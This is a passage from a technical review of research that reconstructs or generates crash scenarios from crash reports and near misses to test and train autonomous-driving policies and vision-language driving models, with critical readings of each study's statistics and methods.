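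| Parashar and Fan | 235 usable out of 2,295, grouped into 20 scenes | 17 scenes matched all the chosen coded fields | a simple rule-based driver tested, none trained |

The four results are not comparable, and TRACE's 52% is probably the most informative because it counts every report that failed at any stage. Bridges, tunnels and other vertical features ruled out 17 reports, missing information 10, and inconsistent locations 8. Of the 65 crashes that got a map, 13 did not produce a collision. Of the 52 that did, 23 were head-on and 19 were at an angle. Near misses tend to leave out severe encounters like these, but TRACE also leaves out crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or more than two vehicles, which it does not support.

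CrashAgent's 92% collision rate, compared with 8% for a plain vision-language model, mostly shows that its search worked, because the genetic algorithm was looking for numbers that make the vehicles collide. In a test on 100 reports, the system got the numbers of lanes right in 49.5% of cases, compared with 40.7% without its road-building tools. It placed the vehicles correctly relative to each other at the start in a little over 60% of the scenes. Many of the simulated collisions must therefore have happened on inaccurate roads or from the wrong starting positions.

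Safa and colleagues report 99% agreement between the model's forms and forms that people filled in. Agreement was 100% for weather and roads, 97% for vehicles and 98% for traffic rules. The published form has no entry for speed, the most uncertain part of the reconstruction, so speed does not affect the 99% figure. Safa and colleagues say that such a comparison is reliable only if the people agree with each other, but they quote an agreement score from earlier work and give none for their own annotators.

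Safa and colleagues also ran scenes with Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, controlling the ego vehicle. The number of traffic violations closely matched what two human assessors expected. This is good evidence that the scenes contain the violations in the reports, but weaker evidence about Autoware's driving, because a scenario can impose a violation that is not the software's mistake. In the T-junction scene, for example, the report described a brake failure, and the scenario forced a vehicle into the junction.

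Parashar and Fan's scenes depart furthest from the original crashes. From 2,295 company reports, they removed those with redacted narratives and kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning. They sorted the remaining 235 into 20 groups, and a language model wrote a new narrative for each group, adapted to what the simulator could do. When the original narratives contained nothing useful, the model invented an account. It could also replace crashes with a careless other driver if the researchers considered them irrelevant to testing the policy. In several of the new narratives, the other car accelerates and then brakes abruptly, one of the few behaviours the simulator offered.

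The ego vehicle in these scenes followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Four scenes ended in a collision on the first attempt. All four contained roadworks, in one case by mistake, and Parashar and Fan note that this driver often hit the cones. For the other 16 scenes, a language model adjusted the scenario to bring the cars closer together. Parashar and Fan call this "fine-tuning", but it did not change the driver. The smallest gap shrank in 14 of the 16 scenes, but in 12 of those it was still above 5 m. Most of these scenes therefore did not bring the ego vehicle close to a crash, even though they came from crash reports.

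### Many different crashes fit one narrative

A simple calculation for case 128697 shows how much the missing numbers matter. Suppose V1's left side is 0.8 m from the centreline, and V2 is 1.8 m over the line when the cars meet, so they overlap by 1 m. V1's driver takes 1 s to react and then steers right with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², which moves her car 1 m in another 0.7 s. To avoid the crash, she needs 1.7 s between the moment V2 crosses the line and the moment the cars meet. The time she actually has is

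1.8 m / (speed of V2 × sine of its drift angle).

| Drift angle | V2 at 10 m/s | V2 at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 5.2 s, avoidable | 2.6 s, avoidable |
| 5° | 2.1 s, avoidable | 1.0 s, crash |
| 10° | 1.0 s, crash | 0.5 s, crash |

All six versions fit a report that V2 "drifted to the left". At 5°, doubling V2's speed makes the crash unavoidable for an ordinary driver, because V1's driver would have to start steering within about 0.3 s. An automated vehicle that reacted faster might still avoid it. The starting distance between the cars doesn't rule out any of the versions either, since one can always choose a distance that makes the cars meet at the right moment.

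The default range of 8 to 12 m/s can therefore skew the result. With a drift of 5°, every speed in that range leaves at least 1.7 s, so all 2,000 random versions could be avoidable even if the real crash was not. More versions help only if the range includes the real speed, and 36 km/h, the middle of the range, seems slow for a crash after which a belted driver was airlifted.

The narrative also contains evidence of the vehicles' headings at impact. V2 came to rest facing about 67° anticlockwise from east after turning about 40°, so it was probably pointing about 27° to the left of its lane at impact. By the same reasoning, V1 was probably pointing about 12° to the right of its lane. These angles suggest that V2 crossed steeply, that V1 had already begun to swerve, or both. They are rough, because a compass point such as "east-southeast" covers more than 20° and the road may not have run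 exactly east to west, but they make the shallow drifts in the table less likely. A reconstruction engineer could combine the angles with the damage and the final positions to narrow down the speeds, but Safa and colleagues' form has no entries for what happened after the impact.

These errors matter most when deciding whether a policy would have prevented a particular crash, because the answer can change with the assumed speed or angle. They matter less in training. The simulator computes the consequences of each action in the version it runs, so a policy can learn something true about a 10 m/s encounter even if the real one was at 20 m/s. The mix of versions still matters, because a policy that trains only on slow ones will learn little about encounters that leave it one second to react. A policy also learns nothing from versions in which every plan ends in the same crash, unless the reward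 distinguishes harder impacts from gentler ones.

### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Waymo had done a more careful version of this some years earlier, with engineers instead of language models. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) replaced human drivers with the company's software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where its robotaxis operate. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The study stopped at 2017 because records of later crashes might have been incomplete, according to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021). The researchers obtained usable records for 92 crashes and dropped one because the road had changed. They then excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's cars, such as motorcycles and lorries, and roads that lacked a suitable map or had a speed limit above 45 mph, which left 72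 crashes.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would run the simulations or why. It used police reports and diagrams and, for some crashes, photographs, witness statements, surveillance footage, or data from a car's event recorder. For each crash, the researchers identified the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, and the responder, who had to react to it. They then ran 91 simulations, putting Waymo's software in each role where possible.

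The researchers worked out where the two vehicles would meet if neither driver reacted. They then started Waymo's car at a point from which, driving normally, it would get there at the same moment as the other car. This point was far enough back that the other car was still out of sensor range. Starting from the human driver's position would have made the test unfair. If the human was driving 20 mph over the limit, for example, Waymo's software, which keeps to the limit, would reach the junction later and might avoid hitting the other car without ever detecting it. The other driver in the simulation never took evasive action, even if the real one had.

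| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because many of the human initiators had run a red light, failed to give way or drifted out of their lane, and software that doesn't do these things won't start the same crash. Likewise, any working policy would do better than the sleeping driver in case 128697. According to the study itself, automated vehicles may also cause crashes in ways that people don't, which human crash records can't reveal.

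The responder results are more useful, because the software had to deal with someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 crashes, and in 20 of them it did not need to brake hard or steer sharply, usually because it had slowed down early. In the four crashes that it made less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind.

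Even with this much evidence, the study used only one reconstruction per crash, except when the timing of a traffic light was uncertain. In those cases, the researchers varied the timing in half-second steps and reported the worst outcome. They also ran every case five times and got almost identical results, but each run used the same speeds and positions, so the agreement shows that the software was consistent without showing that the reconstruction was right. Scanlon and colleagues say that in some crashes at junctions, small changes could have turned a collision into a near miss or the reverse. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the self-driving car's view.

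The original drivers were an easy standard to beat, since all of them had been in a fatal crash. A follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compared the software with a model of human driving in the same reconstructed crashes. In the 16 cases where a conflict developed, the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the human model removed 84%. The software drove in both versions until the conflict began, so the comparison covers only the emergency response. By this estimate, a human who approached as cautiously as the software and then reacted as the model does would also have removed most of the risk.

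Both studies used the reconstructed crashes to test the software, not to train it. The 2021 study warns that judging the software by these crashes alone would risk fitting its design to them. Waymo considers any collision it learns of for inclusion in a larger library of thousands of test scenes.

### Moving crash patterns into ordinary recordings

One can simulate a crash by keeping a recording of ordinary traffic and adding only the movements that led to a crash somewhere else, rather than rebuilding a whole crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CrashSim. CrashSim starts from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 urban recordings of 20 s each. GPT-4o receives an overhead picture and a description of the scene, and picks a nearby vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. Its instructions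 include NHTSA statistics on how common each type of crash is.

CrashSim then searches for a similar encounter in a library of real crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large American study of everyday driving. Instruments in the cars recorded these events, so researchers could reconstruct how the vehicles moved over time instead of guessing from a narrative. However, such studies capture few severe crashes.

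From the matching event, CrashSim takes six seconds of the other vehicle's movement, divided into 12 steps of half a second. Each step consists of a distance Δℓ and a change of heading Δθ. CrashSim replays the steps from the chosen vehicle's current position p and heading θ:

new heading = θ + Δθ

new position = p + Δℓ × (cos(θ + Δθ/2), sin(θ + Δθ/2))

If the original vehicle covered 5 m while turning 4° to the left in one step, the chosen vehicle is meant to do the same from its own position. A diffusion model then generates paths for all the surrounding vehicles. It steers the chosen vehicle to move like the original and towards a collision, and penalises leaving the road or hitting anything else.

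CrashSim borrows movement from a library to correct a common fault in synthetic crashes, where the other car often accelerates straight into the ego vehicle. Real drivers tend to brake before an impact, even if too late. Emergency reactions took up 32% of the recorded sequence in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% in CrashSim's without the library. CrashSim is still well short of the real figure, and part of its improvement comes from rewarding scenes for following the same stages that the evaluation measures. The mix of crash types is closer to reality. About 9% of the scenes would have to change category to match the real distribution, compared with 28% without GPT-4o's analysis of the scene.

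Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to make nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes, and tested five driving policies on it in closed loop. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst policies was 0.08 on the ordinary recordings and 0.58 on nuCrash. The crash scenes clearly distinguish between the policies better, but nobody has shown that this ranking matches how often the policies would crash on real roads. CrashSim also designed each crash around the human driver's path, so a policy that drives differently may avoid the other car just by being somewhere else. Peng and colleagues suggest training on nuCrash as future work, and note that it would have to avoid making ordinary driving worse.

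In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to generate crashes of a chosen type. Although the title refers to human crash data, the crashes in their experiments were synthetic. For a one-way road, they combined cars from different moments in recordings of German motorways so that the cars collided. For a junction, they ran a traffic model until it produced collisions. In each setting, they collected 7,000 examples of each of three crash types.

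The CRAG system describes each example with seven numbers for the relative position, headings and speeds of the two vehicles. A neural network compresses these to five, so crashes of the same type end up close together. During a simulation, CRAG makes 30 small adjustments to the model that predicts how traffic will move, each bringing the predicted encounter closer to the chosen type. The baseline instead picks the most dangerous of the model's existing predictions.

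| Setting and intended crash | Baseline: any crash | Baseline: intended crash | CRAG: any crash | CRAG: intended crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way road, left sideswipe | 1.7% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| One-way road, right sideswipe | 2.9% | 0.7% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| One-way road, frontal | 4.5% | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Junction, left sideswipe | 5.2% | 1.0% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Junction, right sideswipe | 4.6% | 1.4% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
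| Junction, frontal | 5.6% | 1.2% | 19.3% | 3.5% |

CRAG produced many more crashes than the baseline, but its control over the type of crash was uneven. That control worked well for sideswipes on the one-way road. At the junction, about half or more of the crashes were of an unrequested type, and frontal crashes on the one-way road were rarer than under the baseline. The study reports that the generated crashes resemble the "crash data", which were the researchers' own synthetic examples. It did not train a driving policy on the results and left tests with a range of driving systems to future work.

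### Training on the results

Researchers have trained driving policies on generated collisions in studies that did not use reconstructed crash reports. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) describes a method that turns ordinary driving recordings into five types of collision, with a chosen time before impact. Existing policies failed more often in these scenes, and training them further on the scenes made them more robust.

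The NVIDIA experiment, in which adding crash scenes improved a policy's score on synthetic crashes, came closer to using real reports. Its scene generator originally used text from crash reports. Wang and colleagues found that text redundant and ambiguous, so they replaced it with descriptions of an ego vehicle driving normally while other vehicles hit it from various directions. The improvement is therefore evidence for training on collisions in general, but it doesn't show whether the details in real reports add anything. To find out, someone would have to train one policy on crashes reconstructed from reports and another on an equal number of invented crashes of the same types, then test both on real crashes that neither had trained on.

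## Experiments that give crash reports to language models

Engineers can use a crash report without turning it into a simulation, by leaving it as text and giving it to a vision-language model. Patrikar and colleagues tested whether this improves the model's judgement of driving decisions. They trained no driving policy, and no model's parameters changed. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives a scene and a proposed action for the ego vehicle. It looks up similar scenes in a library of crash reports and ordinary recordings, then gives the action one of three labels:

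- "unsafe" if it would probably cause a collision, break a traffic rule or create a hazard
- "safe" if it is legal and harmless but a reasonable driver wouldn't choose it, such as stopping on a clear road
- "reasonable" if it is safe and a reasonable driver would probably choose it.

A judge that approves only timid actions is useless for driving, because a car can be very safe without ever reaching its destination. The "reasonable" label makes this fault visible.

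### Putting crashes and ordinary driving in one format

The library holds about 1,400 NHTSA crash reports, along with recordings from nuScenes. A language model first rewrites each crash narrative from the ego driver's viewpoint, replacing "V1" with "the ego vehicle", "V2" with something like "the car in front", and compass directions with left and right. It also drops technical detail that seems irrelevant. The choice of ego vehicle matters because it can change the lesson of a crash. If V1 ran into the back of a stationary V2, the lesson for V1 is to brake earlier. Told from V2's viewpoint, the same crash could be mistaken for a warning against stopping, which is the same mistake that a wrong blame label would cause.

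A language model then sorts the rewritten text into what the researchers call a scene-action graph, which has entries for the road, the ego vehicle, its action, the other road users, their actions, and whether anyone collided. For nuScenes, a captioning model first describes a short video clip, and the researchers add the rough positions of nearby road users. The language model sorts this information into the same kind of graph, using the front camera image as well.

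To compare scenes, an embedding model turns each entry into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when the directions are identical. The similarity between a new scene Q and a stored scene G is

S(Q, G) = Σ w_t × (best cosine match between their entries of type t)

where t runs over the types of entry and the weights w_t add up to 1.

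Suppose there are three types (road, ego vehicle and other road users) with equal weights. A stored scene that matches at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.80 and ranks above one that matches at 0.75 on all three. The higher-ranked scene has the right road and manoeuvre but the wrong road user for the car to hit. Enough extra weight on other road users would reverse the order, but Patrikar and colleagues leave learning the weights to future work. Changing the weights can't supply distances that the reports leave out, so a car stopped 30 m ahead and one stopped 60 m ahead may look the same.

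For each judgement, the system adds the proposed action to the new scene's graph and retrieves the most similar stored scenes, or precedents. GPT-4o reads them, with a note of which were crashes, and reasons by analogy before choosing a label.

### What the crash reports changed

Human annotators labelled ten standard actions, such as stopping, accelerating, merging left or nudging right, for scenes from nuScenes. They saw a picture and a short description, so their labels are opinions about actions that mostly never happened. The test set had 1,275 scene-action pairs, 425 for each label. In the table, recall is the share of actions with a given human label that the system labelled the same way.

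| Precedents available | Recall on reasonable actions | Recall on unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% (about 102 of 425) | 72% (about 306) |
| Ordinary driving only | 27% (about 115) | 68% (about 289) |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% (about 225) | 50% (about 213) |

Ordinary recordings alone made little difference, and chance could explain changes of 3 or 4 points. Adding the crash reports moved the two figures by 26 and 18 points, far more than chance would. Comparing the versions with and without crash reports, both of which had the recordings, is also fairest, because the version without precedents used a different prompt. With the reports, the system recognised about 110 more reasonable actions but missed about 76 more unsafe ones.

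Rejecting a reasonable action may waste a few seconds, while approving an unsafe one can cause a crash. But GPT-4o without precedents labelled 37% of the reasonable actions unsafe, and nobody would keep a safety monitor with that many false alarms. None of the versions is close to usable. With the crash reports, the system agreed with the human label in about 54% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing.

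Much of the change seems to be that the system approved actions more often, though Patrikar and colleagues describe it as better calibration. With the crash reports, the system labelled 53% of reasonable actions reasonable, but it also labelled 36% of unsafe actions reasonable.

The paper's counterfactual loop did better on this point. GPT-4o first suggests an alternative to the proposed action, retrieves precedents for that alternative and judges it. It usually does this two or three times, then judges the proposed action in light of the alternatives. Recall on reasonable actions stayed at 53%, and recall on safe ones rose from 58% to 66%. The share of unsafe actions that the system labelled reasonable fell from 36% to 24%, or from about 153 actions to 102. Some of those 51 actions may have been labelled "safe" instead, which is still wrong, but the system got better at telling good driving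 from bad.

A worked example in the paper shows how the loop can go wrong. The proposed action was to nudge left on a city road. GPT-4o first considered a temporary stop, which it labelled safe, and then slowing briefly while curving gently left, which it labelled reasonable. It then approved the nudge because small adjustments to the left had kept cars apart in the retrieved scenes, although the current scene's data listed a vehicle directly to the left. The nudge may still have been fine, depending on the distance to that vehicle, but GPT-4o justified it by what had happened in other places.

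### Why the reports made the model less cautious

Patrikar and colleagues noticed that many unsafe actions got through when the retrieved crash reports didn't closely resemble the scene. Their explanation is that the system treats the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence of safety. Finding no match can look reassuring once the library contains crash reports, though it would mean nothing if the library had none.

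Finding no matching crash is legitimate evidence that an action is safe, but the strength of that evidence should depend on how much the library covers. Suppose that a third of proposed actions are unsafe, as in the test set, and that safe actions never match a crash. If the library contains a match for 90% of unsafe actions, a missing match should lower the probability that an action is unsafe from 33% to about 5%. If it contains a match for only 10%, the probability should fall to 31%. A library of 1,400 reports is probably much closer to the second case, so a missing match should hardly affect the judgement.

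This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The researchers apply it to unsafe actions that the system labelled safe, which were about 14% of the unsafe actions, compared with the 36% that it labelled reasonable. The crash reports may also have shifted the system's standard for "unsafe", which includes breaking a traffic rule or creating a hazard. A rolling stop may look acceptable next to an account of a real collision. Sorting the errors by how closely the best-matching crash report fit the scene would help separate these explanations.

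The researchers propose two remedies but tested neither. The first is a larger and more varied set of crash reports, since budget limits kept them from using all of NHTSA's. The second is to instruct the model, whenever no precedent is similar enough, to think explicitly about how the action could fail. They also consider the full system currently too slow for real-time driving, and suggest using it offline to find interesting scenes and audit policies.

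A larger library would not prevent the retrieval of precedents that resemble the scene but don't apply to it. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with hand-built risk rules instead of crash reports. Its program passes a rule to the vision-language model only if all the rule's conditions hold for particular road users in the scene. Compared with retrieving rules by similarity, this raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions by 2.76 points and the overall planning score by 1.30. On 387 test scenes, 2.76 points equals about 11 scenes, so the evidence is only suggestive. Retrieving more rules by similarity found more that applied but also more that didn't, and did not reliably improve the plans.

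### Training a model on crash data

Other researchers have changed the model itself. The experiment with the most crash records trained a model that doesn't drive. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 70% of 582,307 descriptions of two-vehicle crashes in Michigan. The model learned to predict which hazardous action the police officer had recorded, with 80% accuracy. The researchers then edited the descriptions, for instance to make one driver distracted or a teenager, and measured how the predicted fault shifted. This shows what the model has learned about how officers assign fault, but not whether braking half a second earlier would have prevented the crash.

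In *C-CoT*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) came closer to training a driving model on crash reports. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on DeepAccident, a collection of simulated junction scenes based on NHTSA pre-crash reports. Their 2,496 examples included 948 collisions, and they kept a fifth of the scenes for testing. The model describes the scene, picks out the most important road user, judges the current risk, considers alternative actions and plans a path. The nine alternatives, none of which involves steering, combine one of three choices for the first second (accelerate, hold speed or slow down) with one of the same three for the next two seconds.

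The labels for this training came from a rule under which a situation is unsafe if the time to collision is below 3 s. The rule is simple to compute but ignores speed, so it can label a slow approach unsafe and a fast one safe even when the faster driver has less time left to start braking.

| Version | Recall on unsafe scenes | Planned paths that collide |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL without fine-tuning | 68.7% | 5.03% |
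| Fine-tuned, path only | none given | 4.72% |
| Fine-tuned, no counterfactual step | 78.0% | 3.69% |
| Full C-CoT | 81.9% | 3.52% |

Changes made before the counterfactual step produced most of the improvement over the original model. With about 500 test examples, one collision equals 0.2 percentage points, so the counterfactual step prevented roughly one collision. Even the whole drop from 5.03% to 3.52%, about eight collisions, could be due to chance.

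The counterfactual step seems to have helped more with recognising danger. Recall on the collision examples rose from 70.8% to 81.6%, and accuracy on the safe examples rose from 83.8% to 93.8%. These figures don't fit well with the overall accuracy, which rose only from 83.5% to 85.8%. Nearly all the test examples would have to be safe to give the overall figure without the step, but far fewer to give the figure with it. The size of the benefit is therefore unclear. Tian and colleagues also did not train a model on invented junction crashes for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the link to real reports mattered.

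### A shift towards braking

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, argue that counterfactual training mostly changes which actions a model prefers, without improving its understanding of causes. They also object to how other researchers use the word "counterfactual". In the terminology of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, "If I wait another half second, will I hit that car?" is a question about an intervention. A counterfactual question is about something that has already happened, such as "I stopped in time, but would I have done so if I had waited another half second?" There is more evidence for answering the second question, because a stop with 3.75 m to spare indicates how well the car's tyres grip the road. By this definition, the questions in both C-CoT and Patrikar and colleagues' loop are about interventions.

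Oh and Lee collected 8,005 dashcam videos of crashes and normal driving. For each video, Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote a description, a counterfactual question and answer, and the right decision (stop, decelerate or keep going). Annotators checked 100 of these outputs and found that 14 had serious errors or mentioned things that weren't there. The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of five smaller vision-language models. One version wrote a counterfactual question and answer before deciding, and the other went straight from the description to the decision.

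The right decision was to stop in 336 of the test videos, to decelerate in 336 and to keep going in 672. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions without and then with counterfactual reasoning. The last column averages the three classes, weighted by their number of videos.

| Model | Stop | Decelerate | Keep going | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 29.2 → 24.9 | 78.0 → 67.2 | 51 → 46 |
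| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 22.8 → 26.2 | 83.2 → 78.8 | 52 → 53 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 25.4 → 27.4 | 74.3 → 73.8 | 49 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 38.2 → 36.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 | 45 → 43 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 | 46 → 42 |

Every model got better at stopping when it should, but worse at keeping going when it should. This shift persisted in both models that Oh and Lee tested after reinforcement post-training. Overall accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell for three. A program that always answered "keep going" would score 50%, so these models are weak at the task with or without counterfactuals. Stronger models might respond differently.

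On normal videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 61–69% of cases with counterfactual reasoning and 12–25% without it, depending on the training method. A system like that would be too cautious, whereas Patrikar and colleagues' judge became more permissive when given text about crashes.

How the researchers built the training text may explain part of the difference. For each normal video, the labelling model had to describe something that could go wrong, such as the car ahead stopping suddenly, and it often gave a collision as the result. The trained model therefore learned to write about a crash just before choosing an action, even in quiet traffic. But one of Oh and Lee's tests counts against a simple version of this explanation. When they inserted text into the prompts for normal videos, the models with counterfactual training braked more often after neutral text than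 after text about hazards.

Oh and Lee also tested whether the models were reacting to the cause of each crash. They edited the videos to remove the object that caused the crash, an irrelevant object, or a piece of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was removed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was removed, 55% when an irrelevant object was removed, and 52% when a piece of background was removed. These similar rates are good evidence that the model was not tracking the cause. Running the model twice on the same unaltered video would show how many of the changes were due to randomness in its answers.

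The models' planned paths showed the same caution. Oh and Lee compared models trained with and without counterfactual data from OmniDrive, an earlier driving dataset. In scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, the model trained without the counterfactual data planned such a movement 19% of the time, while the model trained with it did so only 6% of the time. Most of the driving in nuScenes is straight ahead, so a model that rarely steers can still have a low displacement error there. Counterfactual training may therefore appear to help because it matches the mix of manoeuvres in the test.

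### Whether the written reasoning affects the plan

A model can write a sensible explanation but base its planned path on other information. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 50,000 examples of ordinary driving and removed one kind of information at a time. The models planned 3 s ahead, and the closed-loop test replayed the other traffic, which could not react.

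| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, and the car's speed, past path and route | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images and no written reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model drove just as well without camera images as with them, provided it was given its own speed, past path and route. Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores barely changed (92.39 and 92.17), so the written reasoning had almost no influence on the path for these models.

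The result reflects the test as much as the models, because a car can get through most ordinary three-second scenes by continuing what it was doing. To find out whether reasoning helps, researchers need scenes in which the car has to do something different.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, concentrated on harder scenes. Their model first writes a rough plan, such as "accelerate, keep lane". It can then critique what would happen under that plan and revise the plan before producing a path. To train the model to write critiques, the researchers chose scenes in which its first plan had been poor. The test set had about 73,000 samples of human driving. The model produced six paths for each sample, and the table gives their distance from the human's path.

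| Version | Error of the best path | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Before counterfactual training | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
| Counterfactual training, critique when the model chooses | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| Counterfactual training, critique never allowed | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
| Counterfactual training, critique always required | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |
| Extra training on the same scenes without critiques | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |

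The researchers conclude that a model should reason selectively, and the poor result with compulsory critiques supports this. When free to choose, the model wrote a critique in about 15% of cases, mostly difficult ones. But about two-thirds of the improvement in the best path remained when it wrote no critique, and that version had a lower average error. Extra training on the same scenes without critiques did nearly as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the choice of scenes.

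The open-loop collision rate also fell, from 2.24% to 1.91%, when the model could choose whether to write a critique.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) measured reasoning and planning separately. They tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance, which is about 46% for this mix of questions. Ten of the models were built for driving. Those that could be compared with a general model sharing the same language component scored 2 to 34 points lower, so driving training seems to have weakened their ability to answer such questions.

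Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths. With so few models, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed, but the finding is consistent with Song and colleagues' experiment, so a model's good answers about a crash are poor evidence that it would avoid one.

### Driving with stored experience

*XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drives using a library of dangerous situations it has encountered. As in Patrikar and colleagues' study, the language model does not change. XMind gives OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra a description of the last three traffic states on a simulated motorway, and the model chooses whether to speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane in either direction.

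After each practice drive, XMind looks for one critical moment to store. If the drive ended in a crash, this is the last moment when some action could still have avoided it. The simulator goes back to that moment and tries every available action in four versions of the traffic, one unchanged and three in which the other vehicles move differently. Each trial lasts 4 s, and one of two simple driving rules controls the car after the first action. XMind labels an action recoverable if at least one rule avoids a crash in every version, and dangerous if both rules crash in at least half of them. It stores the moment only if both recoverable and dangerous actions were available.

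Each memory therefore has examples on both sides of the safety limit, which a crash report lacks because it records only what the driver did. In one stored case, with a serious threat ahead, the car could still avoid a crash in all four versions by moving to the right, while staying in lane at any speed or moving to the left always ended in a crash.

On the road, GPT-6-Astra first chooses an action without consulting the library. If a nearby vehicle poses enough risk, XMind retrieves the most similar memory, and the model chooses again only if the action recommended in that memory is different. If no memory matches, the model keeps its first choice, so a missing precedent cannot make it less cautious. This avoids the problem that Patrikar and colleagues found.

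XMind completed 93.3%, 90.0% and 83.3% of drives without a crash in three traffic settings. RESPOND, the strongest earlier system tested, completed 86.7%, 83.3% and 76.7%. Guo and colleagues describe three rounds of 30 drives per setting. If the rates cover all 90 drives in each setting, the combined difference is a little over two standard errors. But every published rate is a multiple of 1/30, so each may come from only 30 drives, in which case chance is a reasonable explanation for the difference. XMind drove at about the same speed as RESPOND, but more slowly than the other two systems in the comparison, which crashed more often.

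A separate set of tests in the densest traffic shows which parts mattered:

| Version | Drives without a crash |
|---|---|
| Current traffic state only | 50.0% |
| Last three traffic states | 66.7% |
| Plus stored memories, with advice written by the language model | 78.9% |
| Plus stored memories, with advice tested in the simulator | 83.3% |
| The same, with memories from matching traffic | 90.0% |

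Stored experience clearly helped. Testing the alternatives in the simulator, the counterfactual part of the method, added 4.4 percentage points over letting the language model reflect on what had gone wrong. With 90 drives per version, that is a difference of four drives, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also tested 30 memories from the simulator on 231 risky events in real traffic recordings. They compared the language model's actions with those of the human drivers, using the same kind of simulated trials that had built the memories. In recordings from German motorways, the model reduced the average peak risk by 1.7% without the memories and 3.6% with them. In a set of American recordings, it reduced the risk by 7.4% without them and 9.1% with them. In the third set, which Guo and colleagues call "extreme", the reduction was slightly smaller with the memories, at 1.8%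 instead of 2.0%. In that set, the memories had led the model to make two lane changes and one decision to hold speed instead of slowing down.

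## Experiments that train on near misses and on a policy's own failures

XMind goes back to the last moment when the car could still have avoided a crash and stores what it finds there as text. Other researchers use such moments to change the driving policy's parameters. Some of this work grew out of dense reinforcement learning, a technique for testing automated vehicles.

### Dense reinforcement learning

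In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to put an automated car in danger. In one experiment, a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and received a reward of 20 if the car crashed and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because almost every moment it learned from was uneventful.

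To fix this, the researchers edited each simulated drive before the network learned from it. A program estimates at every step how likely the car is to crash within a short time, such as one second. It deletes the steps where that risk is negligible and joins up the rest. Suppose a drive has 100 steps and only steps 40, 41 and 90 are dangerous. The edited drive contains only those three, so credit for a crash at the end passes directly from step 90 to step 41, skipping the 48 uneventful steps between them. In the experiment, this removed 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the drives, and the network then learned to cause crashes. The justification is the variance argument that Liu and Feng later popularised.

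Measuring a crash rate takes more care, since a car that crashes under constant attack may be perfectly good in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues therefore had the other vehicles drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only occasionally, with a learned probability. Each crash then counts with the weight

probability of these events in natural traffic / probability of these events in the test.

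If a certain cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the test as in natural traffic, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

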